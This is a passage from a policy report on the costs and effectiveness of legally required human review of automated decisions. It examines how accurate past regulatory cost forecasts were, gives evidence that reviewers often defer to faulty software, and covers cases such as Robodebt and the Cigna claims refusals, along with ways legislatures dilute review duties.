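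The other obstacle is a lack of data. In the Resources interview *The Real Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations*, Morgenstern said that companies keep their costs confidential and that nobody routinely collects them after a rule takes effect. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to check some of its own estimates, scarce information on costs often limited the work (EPA 2014). The cost of human review would be even harder to measure, because a credit manager who rereads a few refusals between other tasks is unlikely to record the time.

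The Paperwork Reduction Act, which makes agencies justify the forms they send to businesses, may add to the difficulty. An expert who reviewed a draft of the White House's report worried that the act would hinder surveys of compliance costs. The budget office replied that agencies need to justify these surveys too.

Researchers study the rules for which data happen to exist. Many of the studies concern power stations, because government agencies already collect detailed figures on each boiler. Morgenstern's team first planned to study whole classes of rules, to avoid accusations of picking convenient cases, but dropped the plan for lack of data.

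Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2023), in *A Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, recommend that agencies plan data collection when they adopt a rule. Collecting the data would be fairly cheap for human review, since the software that shows reviewers a file could record when they open and close it. The European Commission's 2021 assessment of the AI Act includes a chapter on monitoring the law's actual impacts.

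### The record for environmental and safety rules

Harrington and colleagues asked more than 50 experts for rules that had both an official cost forecast and a detailed later study. Several experts were confident that a particular rule had both, but the researchers could not find the evidence. They ended up with 25 rules, mostly American. They called a forecast accurate if the realized cost fell within its stated range or, if the forecast was a single figure, within 25 per cent of that figure.

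The White House's budget office later applied the same 25 per cent test to 47 federal rules from 1975 to 1996.

| Forecasts checked | Too high | Too low | Accurate | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, total cost | 12 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Harrington and colleagues, cost per unit | 12 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| White House, cost | 16 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| White House, without appliance standards | 12 | 12 | 10 | 7 |

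The 1999 paper's abstract lists six forecast totals as too low, but its results table and text list two. The journal version, published under the same title (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), covered 28 rules. The forecast total was too high for 14 and too low for three.

These numbers support the common belief that governments overestimate the cost of rules. The forecasts of total cost were too high mainly because the rules achieved less than expected. The US workplace safety agency, for example, overestimated the reduction in hazards for five of eight rules and never underestimated it. Forecasts of the cost per unit, which is usually the cost of removing a given amount of pollution, were not consistently too high. The EPA's were too high for three rules, too low for four and accurate for four, and the safety agency's erred about equally in both directions.

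Estimates of cost per unit were consistently too high only for rules that let companies choose the cheapest way to cut pollution, for example by trading permits. Seven of the eight rules of this kind cost less than forecast. Human review has no equivalent, because a lender can't meet its own review duty by paying another lender to hear more appeals.

In the White House budget office's sample, the slight lean towards overestimates comes entirely from energy standards for appliances such as air conditioners, whose prices fell faster than officials had predicted. Among the other rules, 12 forecasts were too high and 12 too low. The office used whatever studies it could find, and 13 of the 18 EPA rules in the sample are pesticide bans or restrictions taken from one study. Fifteen of the sample's rules also appear in the review by Harrington and colleagues, so the two reviews are not independent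 evidence.

Both groups had some ties to the agencies. The EPA partly funded Harrington and colleagues, and Morgenstern was on leave from a senior post there. The White House's budget office reviews agencies' estimates before they issue rules. But both groups published their conclusions about each rule, so others can dispute the details.

#### Why most forecasts can be too high without any bias

In *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011), the EPA economist Simpson argues that counting overestimates is a poor test of bias. Suppose nine of ten similar rules turn out to cost $50 million each and the tenth costs $550 million, for an average of $100 million. An official who forecast $100 million for every rule would be right on average but too high on nine of the ten.

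Average ratios mislead too. If an official forecasts $100 million for each of two rules, and one costs $50 million and the other $150 million, the forecasts are again right on average. But the ratios of forecast to cost are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33, so the official appears to have overestimated by a third.

Simpson instead tested whether forecasts were systematically higher or lower than realized costs, and found no proof that they were. The test used only 18 pairs of figures, all that Simpson could extract from the published studies, so it could easily have missed a moderate bias. The evidence that the forecasts were inaccurate is stronger. In the White House budget office's sample, officials overestimated the cost of restricting one pesticide on strawberries by a factor of 24. The largest underestimate the office quantifies is a factor of two, for the extra brake light on cars.

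Simpson also summarises some European studies. Of eight British environmental rules, the forecast was too high for five, too low for two and about right for one. For four of five EU rules, the forecast was at least twice the realized cost. A Dutch forecast for a group of eight environmental rules was much closer, apparently because the country had good statistics to start from. It came to slightly over €12 billion, 13 per cent above the realized cost.

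#### What later studies found

Fraas and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. For nearly 70 per cent of the rules, companies complied in a substantially different way from the one the agency had assumed when it estimated costs. The most common causes of error were a wrong baseline and a failure to allow for new technology. Only a few of the studies measured a rule's total cost, so the review is better evidence of why estimates are wrong than of whether they are too high or too low.

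Companies and farmers often adapt more cheaply than officials expect. Harrington and colleagues mention a case in which US officials thought a limit on a toxic chemical would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Farmers took precautions once the limit was official and had to destroy only three cows.

Morgenstern's project compared forecasts with outcomes 34 times, across 24 rules, and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. But the EPA very greatly underestimated the cost of one rule, which requires fuel companies to show that they have blended enough biofuel into petrol and diesel. Companies can comply by buying credits, and in 2013 and 2014 the price of those credits rose as much as 1,400 per cent above the agency's forecast of the cost. The EPA had counted on advanced biofuels that the industry was slow to develop.

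### When companies comply on paper

In the 1970s the US workplace safety agency ordered steelmakers to control the fumes from coke ovens. The industry spent far less than the agency had forecast. Harrington and colleagues attribute this mainly to incomplete compliance, and treat such cases as overestimates of total cost. The White House's budget office classed the forecast for the same standard as an underestimate, because the equipment the agency had priced turned out not to be feasible. Both labels are defensible, since Harrington and colleagues were describing what companies spent, while the budget office was describing what full compliance would have cost.

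The agency made a similar mistake with its standard on lead. It assumed in its estimate that companies would install equipment to clean the air, but they mostly gave workers protective gear instead. Several years later, the air in the plants still contained extremely high levels of lead.

Lenders may make the same substitution with human review. If a law requires someone to reconsider each refusal properly and lenders find this expensive, some will have an employee approve the software's decisions in a few seconds. Realized spending would then fall below the forecast precisely because officials had underestimated the cost of meaningful review. A survey of lenders' budgets could not reveal this, but records of how long reviewers spent on each case and how often they changed the result might.

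### When the government pays

Governments are known for underestimating the cost of their own projects. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of eight US cities in which local officials grossly underestimated the cost of building and running new railways, in part because federal subsidies rewarded expensive projects. They also describe how Robert Moses, who ran public works in New York from the 1920s to the 1960s, deliberately quoted low prices to win approval, then asked for more money once construction had started.

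They suggest a reason for the contrast with regulation. When an agency underestimates what a rule will cost companies, the companies complain and the agency corrects the figure. Companies have much less reason to point out an overestimate. An agency and its building contractor, however, both want the project to go ahead, and neither gains from drawing attention to the true cost.

The government pays for human review by a benefits office, as it does for a public project, so the tendency of environmental forecasts to be too high is a poor guide to fiscal notes. Colorado's fiscal note, for example, put the cost at zero, and a year later the governor put it at nearly $5 million, although neither figure is a measured cost. The comparison with public projects is imperfect, because a benefits office that expects extra work has reason to ask for more staff, as Colorado's courts did.

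### Internal-control audits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Section 404 requires the managers of public companies to assess and report on their internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent errors and fraud in the accounts. According to GAO (2025), the audit office of Congress, an outside auditor must also check this assessment for some companies.

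This resembles AI oversight more than a limit on fumes does, because much of the cost is staff time, the company has to document how it catches mistakes, and people can disagree about how much proof is enough. One difference is that the work does not grow with each customer complaint.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, forecast in 2003 that the rule would cost about $1.24 billion a year, or $91,000 per company, according to GAO. The $91,000 was for companies' internal work. Many companies ridiculed that figure as too low once the bills arrived, the magazine CFO reports.

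The best-known figures on first-year costs come from Financial Executives International. Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates* reports them alongside the costs companies had predicted in the association's earlier surveys.

| Average per company | Predicted, January 2004 | Predicted, July 2004 | Reported, March 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal work | $613,250 | $1,283,385 | $1,337,935 |
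| Outside help | $732,100 | $1,037,100 | $1,716,987 |
| Auditors' fees for the check | $590,100 | $823,200 | $1,301,050 |
| **Total** | **$1,935,450** | **$3,143,685** | **$4,355,972** |

The reported total is 48 times the SEC's $91,000, but that comparison is unfair. The total includes auditors' fees, and the 217 companies, with average revenue of $5 billion, were far larger than the typical company in the SEC's forecast. The association's members also had an interest in showing that the work was expensive, because they had to do it.

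The companies' own predictions are more revealing, because they were too low even though the companies knew their own accounts and had reason to exaggerate. In January 2004, about a year before most of them had to finish their first assessment, they expected to pay less than half of what they later reported. All three parts of the cost more than doubled, though the surveys may not have covered exactly the same companies each time.

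#### What the regulator found later

The SEC loosened the requirements in 2007, and over the winter of 2008–09 it ran its own survey to find out whether this had reduced costs. According to SEC (2009), companies that needed an auditor's check spent an average of $2.87 million before the reforms and $2.33 million after them, and expected to spend $2.03 million the following year.

The fairest comparison with the $91,000 forecast is the spending of companies that did only the managers' part. These companies, mostly small, averaged $425,000 before the reforms and $336,000 after, about four to five times the forecast. Larger companies spent much more. Companies that needed the outside check averaged about $2 million before the reforms, excluding auditors' fees, so roughly 600 of them would have spent as much as the SEC forecast for all 13,600. Companies with high costs may have been more likely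 to answer the survey, but this bias would have to be enormous to explain the gap.

The forecast was much closer for a typical small company. The median cost for companies that did only the managers' part was $111,000 before the reforms and $162,000 after. Lord & Benoit, a consultancy that helps small companies comply, put their average first-year cost at $78,474, including $53,724 for the managers' assessment, according to CFO. The consultancy relied on data from 29 companies and published accounts, and it had a reason to make compliance look affordable. Still, the evidence suggests that $91,000 was a fair guess for a typical small company but far too low as an average. Officials would also underestimate the average cost of human review if they based their estimate on the median lender's review times.

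The 2007 reforms also suggest how much the standard of proof matters. The SEC issued guidance on how managers should do their assessment and approved a new standard for auditors. Average costs among companies with an auditor's check fell by 19 per cent. Part of the fall probably came from practice, because companies with more years of experience reported lower costs relative to their size. Among companies in their first year of compliance, average costs in the survey did not fall by a statistically significant amount after the reforms. First-year measurements therefore overstate the long-run cost, but even the later costs were several times the forecast.

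### Privacy rules and health software

Companies have had to comply with the GDPR since 2018, but surveys of their total spending on it can't be used to check an estimate for human review. The right to human review in Article 22 is a small part of the regulation, which also covers matters such as security and privacy notices. The survey of small and medium-sized firms that the Commission cited in 2021 measured total spending. It also reported only how many firms spent more than a set amount, so officials can't calculate total spending from it.

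California's 2019 estimate for its first privacy regulations is of limited use because those regulations came before the state's rules on automated decisions. Comparing that estimate with what businesses later spent could show whether the state's forecasts tend to be too high, but not whether its estimate for the later rules allows enough hours for automated decisions.

In a narrower case, US officials' 2025 estimate of the cost of safety tests for health-record software was more than four times their 2015 forecast. The new estimate relies on information from developers who wanted the tests abolished, so the true error may be smaller. But the work was similar to testing whether an overseer can catch a system's mistakes, and the forecast was too low, as it was for Sarbanes-Oxley.

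### Measuring duties that apply to software

New York City requires employers that use certain hiring software to have it audited for bias. If a law like this covered 1,000 employers and an audit cost $20,000, the forecast would be $20 million. If only 50 employers obtained an audit, they would spend $1 million, and the forecast would look 20 times too high even though the audit price used in it was correct. Some of the other 950 might be breaking the law, while others might have stopped using the software or changed how they used it so that the law no longer applied. An evaluation would have to separate these groups, because only the employers breaking the law could face the full cost later if the city enforced it.

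The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, comes closer to human review of individual decisions. Users can complain when a platform removes their post, and the platform may not decide the complaint solely by automated means. Platforms must also publish how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed and how many people they employ to moderate content. Officials usually have to guess such numbers when they estimate the cost of appeals.

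The reports still omit how long each review takes. Suppose a platform receives 200,000 complaints a year and employs 100 moderators who each work 1,600 hours. If they did nothing but hear complaints, they would have 48 minutes for each one. They also check posts that nobody has complained about, so 48 minutes is a maximum. If they spent a tenth of their time on complaints, each complaint would get under five minutes. A high reversal rate would show that reviewers had the power to change decisions, but also that the first decisions were poor. A complaint about a deleted comment may take far less time than an appeal against a refused loan, which would make the number of complaints more useful to forecasters than the time spent on each.

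Surveys of spending on the AI Act cannot yet show the realized cost of human oversight, because the high-risk rules do not yet apply. Companies can report only a forecast or the cost of preparing early. The German AI Association's 2025 figures come from a group that represents AI companies, and the Commission's small survey for the Digital Omnibus covered companies that had volunteered to comply early. Such companies may exaggerate their costs, but the Sarbanes-Oxley companies also had an interest in high figures, and their first predictions were less than half of what they later reported.

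The duty to train staff about AI was an exception because it already applied, so companies could report what they had spent. But the Commission's survey included too many large companies to show what small firms typically spent.

### The likely direction of error for human review

Estimates of the cost of human review are more likely to be too low than too high for an organisation that actually carries out the review. The main evidence is Sarbanes-Oxley, where the regulator and the companies both underestimated the cost of a duty that consisted largely of checking and documenting. Costs were also underestimated in the health software case. However, these are only two cases, and the environmental record shows no general tendency to underestimate the cost per unit.

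Human review may also be less likely than the appliance standards to turn out cheaper than expected. Manufacturers found better ways to build an air conditioner, but a review depends mainly on a person's attention. Software that finds the relevant payslip or shows which facts led to a refusal might well halve the time a review takes. Beyond some point, though, reviewers can save more time only by no longer considering the case.

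An estimate of the total cost for a whole country could be too high even if it understates the cost of each review. Fewer people may appeal than expected, some organisations may ignore the law, and others may change how they make decisions so that it doesn't apply. If officials expect 5 per cent of refused applicants to appeal and only 1 per cent do, each review could take four times as long as forecast and the total would still be below the estimate.

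## What the estimates leave out

The European Commission's draft assessment of the AI Act gave the law's main costs in euros but put no figure on any benefit. The table of benefits attached to the Regulatory Scrutiny Board's second opinion lists "fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as "not quantifiable".

### Benefits without a price

A note to the table defines "not quantifiable" as impossible to calculate, and gives the value of avoiding violations of fundamental rights as an example. Higher trust in AI and wider use of it fall under "not directly quantifiable", which means officials could in theory calculate them with much more data or many assumptions.

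Some of the difficulties in estimating the benefits are real. Nobody buys or sells fair treatment, so it has no market price. Officials also had no count of the people whom AI systems wrongly refuse, so they could not say how many the law would help. And putting a price on a right can suggest that companies may violate it whenever that is cheaper. The need for assumptions is a much weaker excuse for leaving the benefits out, because the cost estimates also rest on assumptions, including the 0.1 FTE for human oversight.

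Officials could still price part of the benefit of human review. If a bank wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person may borrow €10,000 elsewhere at 12 per cent interest instead of 7, and pay an extra €500 in a year. That figure leaves out the insult and the worry, but it is closer to the true benefit than giving no figure at all.

They could also work backwards from the cost. The hypothetical lender from earlier sections would spend about €107,000 a year on a ten-minute check of all 20,000 refusals. If the reviewers corrected 1 per cent of them, each of the 200 corrections would cost about €533. A legislator would then only have to judge whether a wrongful refusal does at least €533 worth of harm. If 100 of the 1,000 appeals succeeded, each correction made on appeal would cost €160.

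A drawback of partial valuation is that lost money is a poor measure of harm to people who have little. Wrongly losing a €200 benefit may matter more to a poor family than paying €5,000 in extra interest does to a business owner. An assessment can address this by also reporting the number of people harmed.

### One cent or €16

The break-even calculations depend on how many mistakes reviewers correct. Official estimates mostly count reviewers' hours and omit the corrections, so they value an hour of careless review the same as an hour of careful review.

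Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna refused over 300,000 claims for payment in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds reviewing each, according to the news organisation ProPublica, which examined internal company documents with The Capitol Forum. Software called PxDx picked out claims in which the diagnosis was not on Cigna's list for that test or treatment. A doctor then signed the refusals in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

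The next table shows the cost of different review times for 300,000 claims at €32 an hour. A doctor's time costs far more, so every cost in the table would rise in proportion if doctors did the reviews.

| Time per claim | Cost per claim | Total time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | about 1 cent | 100 hours | €3,200 |
| 10 minutes | €5.33 | 50,000 hours | €1.6 million |
| 30 minutes | €16 | 150,000 hours | €4.8 million |

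A law that only required a doctor to sign each refusal would allow any of these.

Cheap review also changed which claims Cigna refused. Former executives told ProPublica that Cigna paid many small bills because an ordinary refusal, which required a nurse and a doctor to read the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, expecting to refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save roughly $2.4 million, or $135 per claim. Reviewing each of those claims in full would have cost more than refusing them saved. An official who estimated the cost of requiring careful review by multiplying 17,800 claims by a few hundred dollars would therefore have overestimated it, because Cigna could have kept paying the claims for $2.4 million.

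Cigna disputes much of this account. In a press statement, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and said it reviewed only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after patients had received them. The company says most patients pay nothing extra after a refusal. In a longer reply, it added that it automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims that go through PxDx, that doctors can resubmit a refused claim with an updated code, and that the savings go to its clients. It also told reporters that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details.

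A 1.2-second review doesn't prove that a refusal was wrong, because a doctor can quickly see that two codes don't match, but it is too short for reading the patient's file. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. The second doctor had evidently looked at the records, so more time alone did not fix the mistake. Few patients get that far, since Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal against a PxDx refusal.

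Patients sued in 2023, arguing that their insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director, and the judge let that argument proceed, as Mondaq explains. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) also dismissed three plaintiffs' complaints about PxDx after finding that it had not handled their claims. A ruling at this stage does not settle who is right, as Courthouse News points out.

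Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard of how fast they cleared PxDx cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists authority among the conditions for real oversight, meaning that people working under a speed target can overrule the software without hurting their careers. An estimate that sets a short time per case can create such a target once managers turn it into a budget.

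### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

Longer reviews help only if reviewers can tell when the software is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an overview of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

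| Radiologists | Correct ratings normally | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

No hospital would keep software that was wrong this often, so the percentages don't apply directly to practice. But rarer errors may be even harder to catch. Bauer argues that people lose the ability to overrule a system when it works well.

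The experiment also suggests that hiring the cheapest reviewer does not always save money. If lending worked the same way, a very experienced reviewer at €32 an hour would correct as many errors per euro as an inexperienced one at €14.

Research on hiring and lending is similarly discouraging. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants. One group had no AI. A second received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third from a model that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one, even though the researchers had told users of the discriminatory model that relying on it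 might lead them to discriminate. Some also overrode the fair model to suit their own prejudices.

The European Commission's 2021 cost estimate does not cover how many errors an overseer would catch. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of an experiment led by its own researchers, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

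Reviewers may be particularly bad at noticing the errors that hurt applicants. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, teachers corrected marks that the researchers had deliberately made too harsh or too lenient. When a mark was too harsh, the teachers' corrected marks were 22 per cent further from the right mark if they thought AI had given the original. When a mark was too lenient, whether they thought AI had given it made no clear difference.

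Laws often try to help reviewers by requiring explanations of the software's output. *From model failure to system harm* cites a trial with 457 clinicians in which biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce this effect. Warnings are cheaper and may work better. According to *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, people take on less of an AI system's bias if someone first warns them that the system can be wrong. But a warning didn't work for the professionals in Italy and Germany.

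#### Ben Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2021) examined 41 laws and official guidelines in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. The paper uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement about a particular decision, which covers much of what this report calls human review.

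Green's first objection is that most research finds people can't do what these policies require. For example, London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. A right to review after the decision also puts the burden on the person the decision has already harmed. Green's second objection is that if reviewers can't catch the errors, their presence makes faulty software look safe and gives the agency and its supplier a junior employee to blame.

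Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green wants it to show in writing that the algorithm suits the task and that any human oversight works. The public would then have to approve it. This would move much of the cost from the reviews to the earlier studies, which officials could price for each system. The studies would also produce the evidence that cost estimates lack.

Some later results are better than Green's argument would predict. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which child protection staff used an algorithm to help decide which families to investigate. The paper estimates that their decisions produced smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and social class than the algorithm alone would have. Green also mentions an older study in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Expertise can't fully explain these results, because the radiologists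 were experts too.

Better review does not always cost more, because software can help reviewers as well as mislead them. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt cases met the legal requirements for a judgment against someone who had not responded. An AI assistant raised their accuracy by 6 per cent and cut the time they spent on each requirement by over a quarter.

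A cost model can also include reviewers' success rate. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of mistakes in US food aid, assumes that staff correct 80 per cent of the real errors that AI flags, then tests 60 and 100 per cent. At 60 per cent, 17 jurisdictions would reach the target using AI flags alone, and 24 would reach it by adding ordinary reviews. An official could test an estimate for loan appeals the same way in an afternoon.

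### Robodebt, Michigan and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Three governments have paid heavily for automated accusations against people on benefits. Only the Dutch government used a model that learned from data, but all three cases show what can happen when nobody with the power to stop a wrong decision examines it properly.

| Case | Savings expected | Errors | Repayments and compensation |
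|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Robodebt | About A$4.8 billion | Unlawful debts for about 433,000 people | A$751 million to repay, A$112 million in compensation, and A$475 million more agreed in 2025 |
| Michigan, MiDAS | Lower staff costs and more money recovered from fraud | About 44,000 wrong findings of fraud | About $21 million repaid and a $20 million settlement |
| Netherlands, childcare benefits | Enough recovered money to pay for the extra fraud checks | More than 40,000 parents | At least €30,000 for each parent, or over €1.2 billion |

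From 2015, Australia's welfare agency used a scheme known as Robodebt to look for people who had earned more than they reported while on benefits. The scheme divided a person's annual income by 26 and assumed that they had earned this amount every fortnight. A student who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and honestly claimed benefits in the second half would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight throughout. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 cases a year and could ask employers for payslips. Robodebt sometimes handled as many in a week and left people to prove that they owed nothing.

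The scheme saved about A$406 million and cost A$971 million, according to the figures in the royal commission's 2023 report. Human review would have prevented most of the harm if reviewers had to obtain payslips before raising a debt, but almost none of it if they had to accept the averaged income. Spending ten hours obtaining payslips for each of the 433,000 people would have cost about €139 million at €32 an hour, less than half of the compensation at recent exchange rates. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several appeals that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge those rulings in court and continued the scheme for over two years.

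Michigan's unemployment agency spent about $47 million on MiDAS, a system it used to accuse people of fraud between 2013 and 2015, often because they had not answered an online questionnaire. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits. When the agency later re-examined its fraud findings, 85 per cent of the 40,195 made by computer alone proved wrong, as did 44 per cent of the 22,589 that involved an employee.

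If the computer's cases had matched the lower error rate of the reviewed cases, which was still above 40%, there would have been about 16,500 fewer false accusations. Half an hour of an employee's time for each case would have cost roughly €643,000, a small fraction of the later repayments and settlement. The real effect of review is uncertain because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways.

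The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims to check, and one of the model's indicators was whether the parent had Dutch nationality. Employees examined the claims it chose, but Amnesty International found that they were not told why the model had flagged a claim as risky. In other cases people made the decision from the start, and parents lost their benefits because fraud teams suspected their childcare agency. Officials read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit if they could not document a small part of it, and the highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019.

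More human review of the same kind would have done little for the parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, since employees and judges had already looked at many of the cases. The parents needed a reviewer who could reject the repayment rule itself, or at least reduce the amount they had to repay. The Dutch government set aside €500 million for compensation in 2020, but the minimum payments alone have since come to more than twice that.

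These sums come from scandals, which most automated systems never cause, so they would be misleading as a general estimate of what review saves. They also include refunds of money people never owed. But an assessment could assign such a failure a small probability and multiply that by its cost. A 1 per cent yearly chance of a €500 million failure gives an expected cost of €5 million a year, enough to pay for about 312,000 half-hour reviews.

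### When review makes decisions worse

Most estimates also leave out the harm reviewers do. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2023) criticises the AI Act's reliance on human oversight, partly because many AI systems are more accurate than most people, even at complex tasks. It favours making developers and deployers liable for harmful results instead.

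A reviewer who is less accurate than the software can add more errors than they remove. Suppose 5 per cent of the lender's 20,000 refusals are wrong. Reviewers who correct 60 per cent of the wrong refusals help 600 people. If they also overturn 5 per cent of the 19,000 correct refusals, they make 950 new mistakes. With these reviewers, checking every refusal reduces errors only if the software gets more than about 7.7 per cent of its refusals wrong.

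Appeals look better by this measure, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. If 200 of the 1,000 appeals are justified, the same reviewers correct 120 errors and make 40 new ones. Applicants can also supply evidence the software never had, such as a payslip, so a reviewer may improve on the decision even when the software is better at judging the original file.

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, but they seldom are. A benefits agency might reasonably accept several undeserved payments to avoid cutting off one disabled person by mistake. In other settings, the reviewers' mistakes do more harm than the algorithm's. Green cites evidence that US judges often overrule an algorithm's advice to release a defendant before trial, and are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

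Delay can cost more than the reviewers' time. If a person had to approve every decision, and each of the lender's 80,000 successful applicants would pay €5 to avoid the wait, the delay would cost those applicants €400,000, while the reviewers' time would cost about €267,000. Under a right of appeal, only people who have already been refused wait for a reviewer.

Kretschmer and colleagues write that watching an algorithm is dull at best, that reviewing disturbing content can cause lasting distress, and that oversight takes highly trained people away from other work. The Standard Cost Model values the lost work at the expert's wage, which is too low where experts are scarce. If a hospital's only radiologist spends an hour a day checking software, the estimate includes an hour's pay but not patients' longer wait for scan results.

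## How cost figures change the strength of the requirements

Legislators who find human review too expensive seldom repeal the right to it. They can instead let fewer people use it or reduce the time reviewers must spend on it. Few people notice these changes, because the law still includes a right to human review.

### Weakening a duty without repealing it

There are at least seven ways to do this:

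1. **Cover fewer systems.** Virginia's HB 2094, a 2025 bill on AI in important decisions, left out 19 kinds of technology, from video games to spreadsheets, as well as regulated insurers. The exemptions are in the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), the text that both chambers passed.
2. **Exempt decisions that involve a person.** California's privacy agency did this when it narrowed its definition of ADMT in 2025.
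3. **Add a qualifier.** Colorado's 2024 law promised an appeal "via human review if technically feasible", according to Plural Policy's *SB24-205* (2024).
4. **Exempt small firms.** California's ADMT rules generally skip smaller firms, unless they buy, sell or share the personal information of 100,000 people. (That exemption comes from the older privacy law, so nobody chose it to make human review cheaper.)
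5. **Move the cost to someone else.** California's SB 7, a 2025 bill on software that manages workers, originally placed duties on software vendors too. The Assembly removed them and left every duty with employers, as the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 7* (2025) records.
6. **Provide no money for reviewers.** Colorado's 2026 law pays for part of a lawyer's time but for no reviewers.
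7. **Start later.** The EU's Digital Omnibus postponed the oversight duties for hiring and credit-scoring software by 16 months.

A change of definition can weaken the requirements most, because it can remove every duty for a given decision. HB 2094 applied only where software was the "principal basis" for a decision, which meant that the company used the output without human involvement "or (ii) meaningful consideration by a human". The "or" makes it unclear whether any human involvement, even a click on "approve", takes a decision outside the law or whether the person has to consider the case properly. Spending three seconds clicking through each of the hypothetical lender's 100,000 decisions would cost about €2,700 a year, while five minutes of real consideration for each would cost about €267,000.

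The right to appeal depended on the same definition. A click before the refusal could therefore deprive an applicant of a proper review afterwards.

Consumer Reports (2025) objected that companies would judge for themselves whether software was the principal basis for a decision. A company that decided it wasn't would no longer have to disclose the software, so an enforcer would struggle to find out if the company was wrong. The privacy group EPIC argues in *Virginia Legislature Passes Weak AI Bill Full of Loopholes* (2025) that employers had already opted out of New York City's law on hiring software in this way. The law firm ZwillGen points out that Colorado's 2026 law has no blanket exclusion for decisions that a person reviews.

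Some legal qualifiers make it easier than others for a company to avoid human review. "Technically feasible" gives a company very little excuse, since a person can nearly always read a file. HB 2094 required human review on appeal only "if technically reasonable and practicable", which gave a company more room to argue that it lacked the staff. Colorado's current law requires a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a company that wants to refuse one has a reason to produce a high cost estimate.

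Moving duties from vendors to their customers can also make each review more expensive. If reviewers need ten extra minutes per case because a vendor doesn't explain how its software works, the lender's 1,000 appeals cost about €5,300 more a year. *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that large technology companies wanted the EU to put more of the burden on deployers, arguing that deployers were best placed to judge a system's effects, and that some human rights groups were sympathetic. The EU kept most duties with providers, whereas Virginia's bill put more duties on deployers than on developers.

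### California's SB 7

The July 2025 version of SB 7 would have required a person to investigate before an employer used software to discipline or fire someone. The worker could then have appealed to a reviewer who had not taken part in the original decision.

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations could not say how many state agencies used such software, so its fiscal analysis, *SB 7* (20 August 2025), gives an illustration. If ten agencies each hired two people at $150,000 a year per person, the cost would be $3 million a year. Those 20 employees would work roughly 32,000 hours a year, enough for 4,000 investigations that each take a full working day. The Labor Commissioner, who would enforce the law, expected to spend at least $603,000 in the first year and $570,000 a year after that. The analysis gives no figure for private employers.

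The committee passed the bill with amendments on 29 August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB7* (2025). By the time the full Assembly voted on 11 September, legislators had removed workers' rights to appeal, to correct wrong data and to sue. They had also changed a ban on relying "primarily" on software for dismissals to a ban on relying "solely" on it, though an employer that relied primarily on the software still needed a human reviewer.

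The penalty changed from $500 per violation to a flat $500. At the $42.67 an hour that California's economists used for compliance officers, $500 pays for about 23 half-hour reviews. An employer that skipped a thousand reviews would have saved over $21,000 in review costs, although public prosecutors could still have sought a court order and punitive damages.

Nobody updated the cost estimate to match the amended bill. The floor analysis from October still says that agencies' costs depend on "the number of appeals" and repeats the $3 million illustration. It also includes employers' objections to private lawsuits, which the bill no longer allowed.

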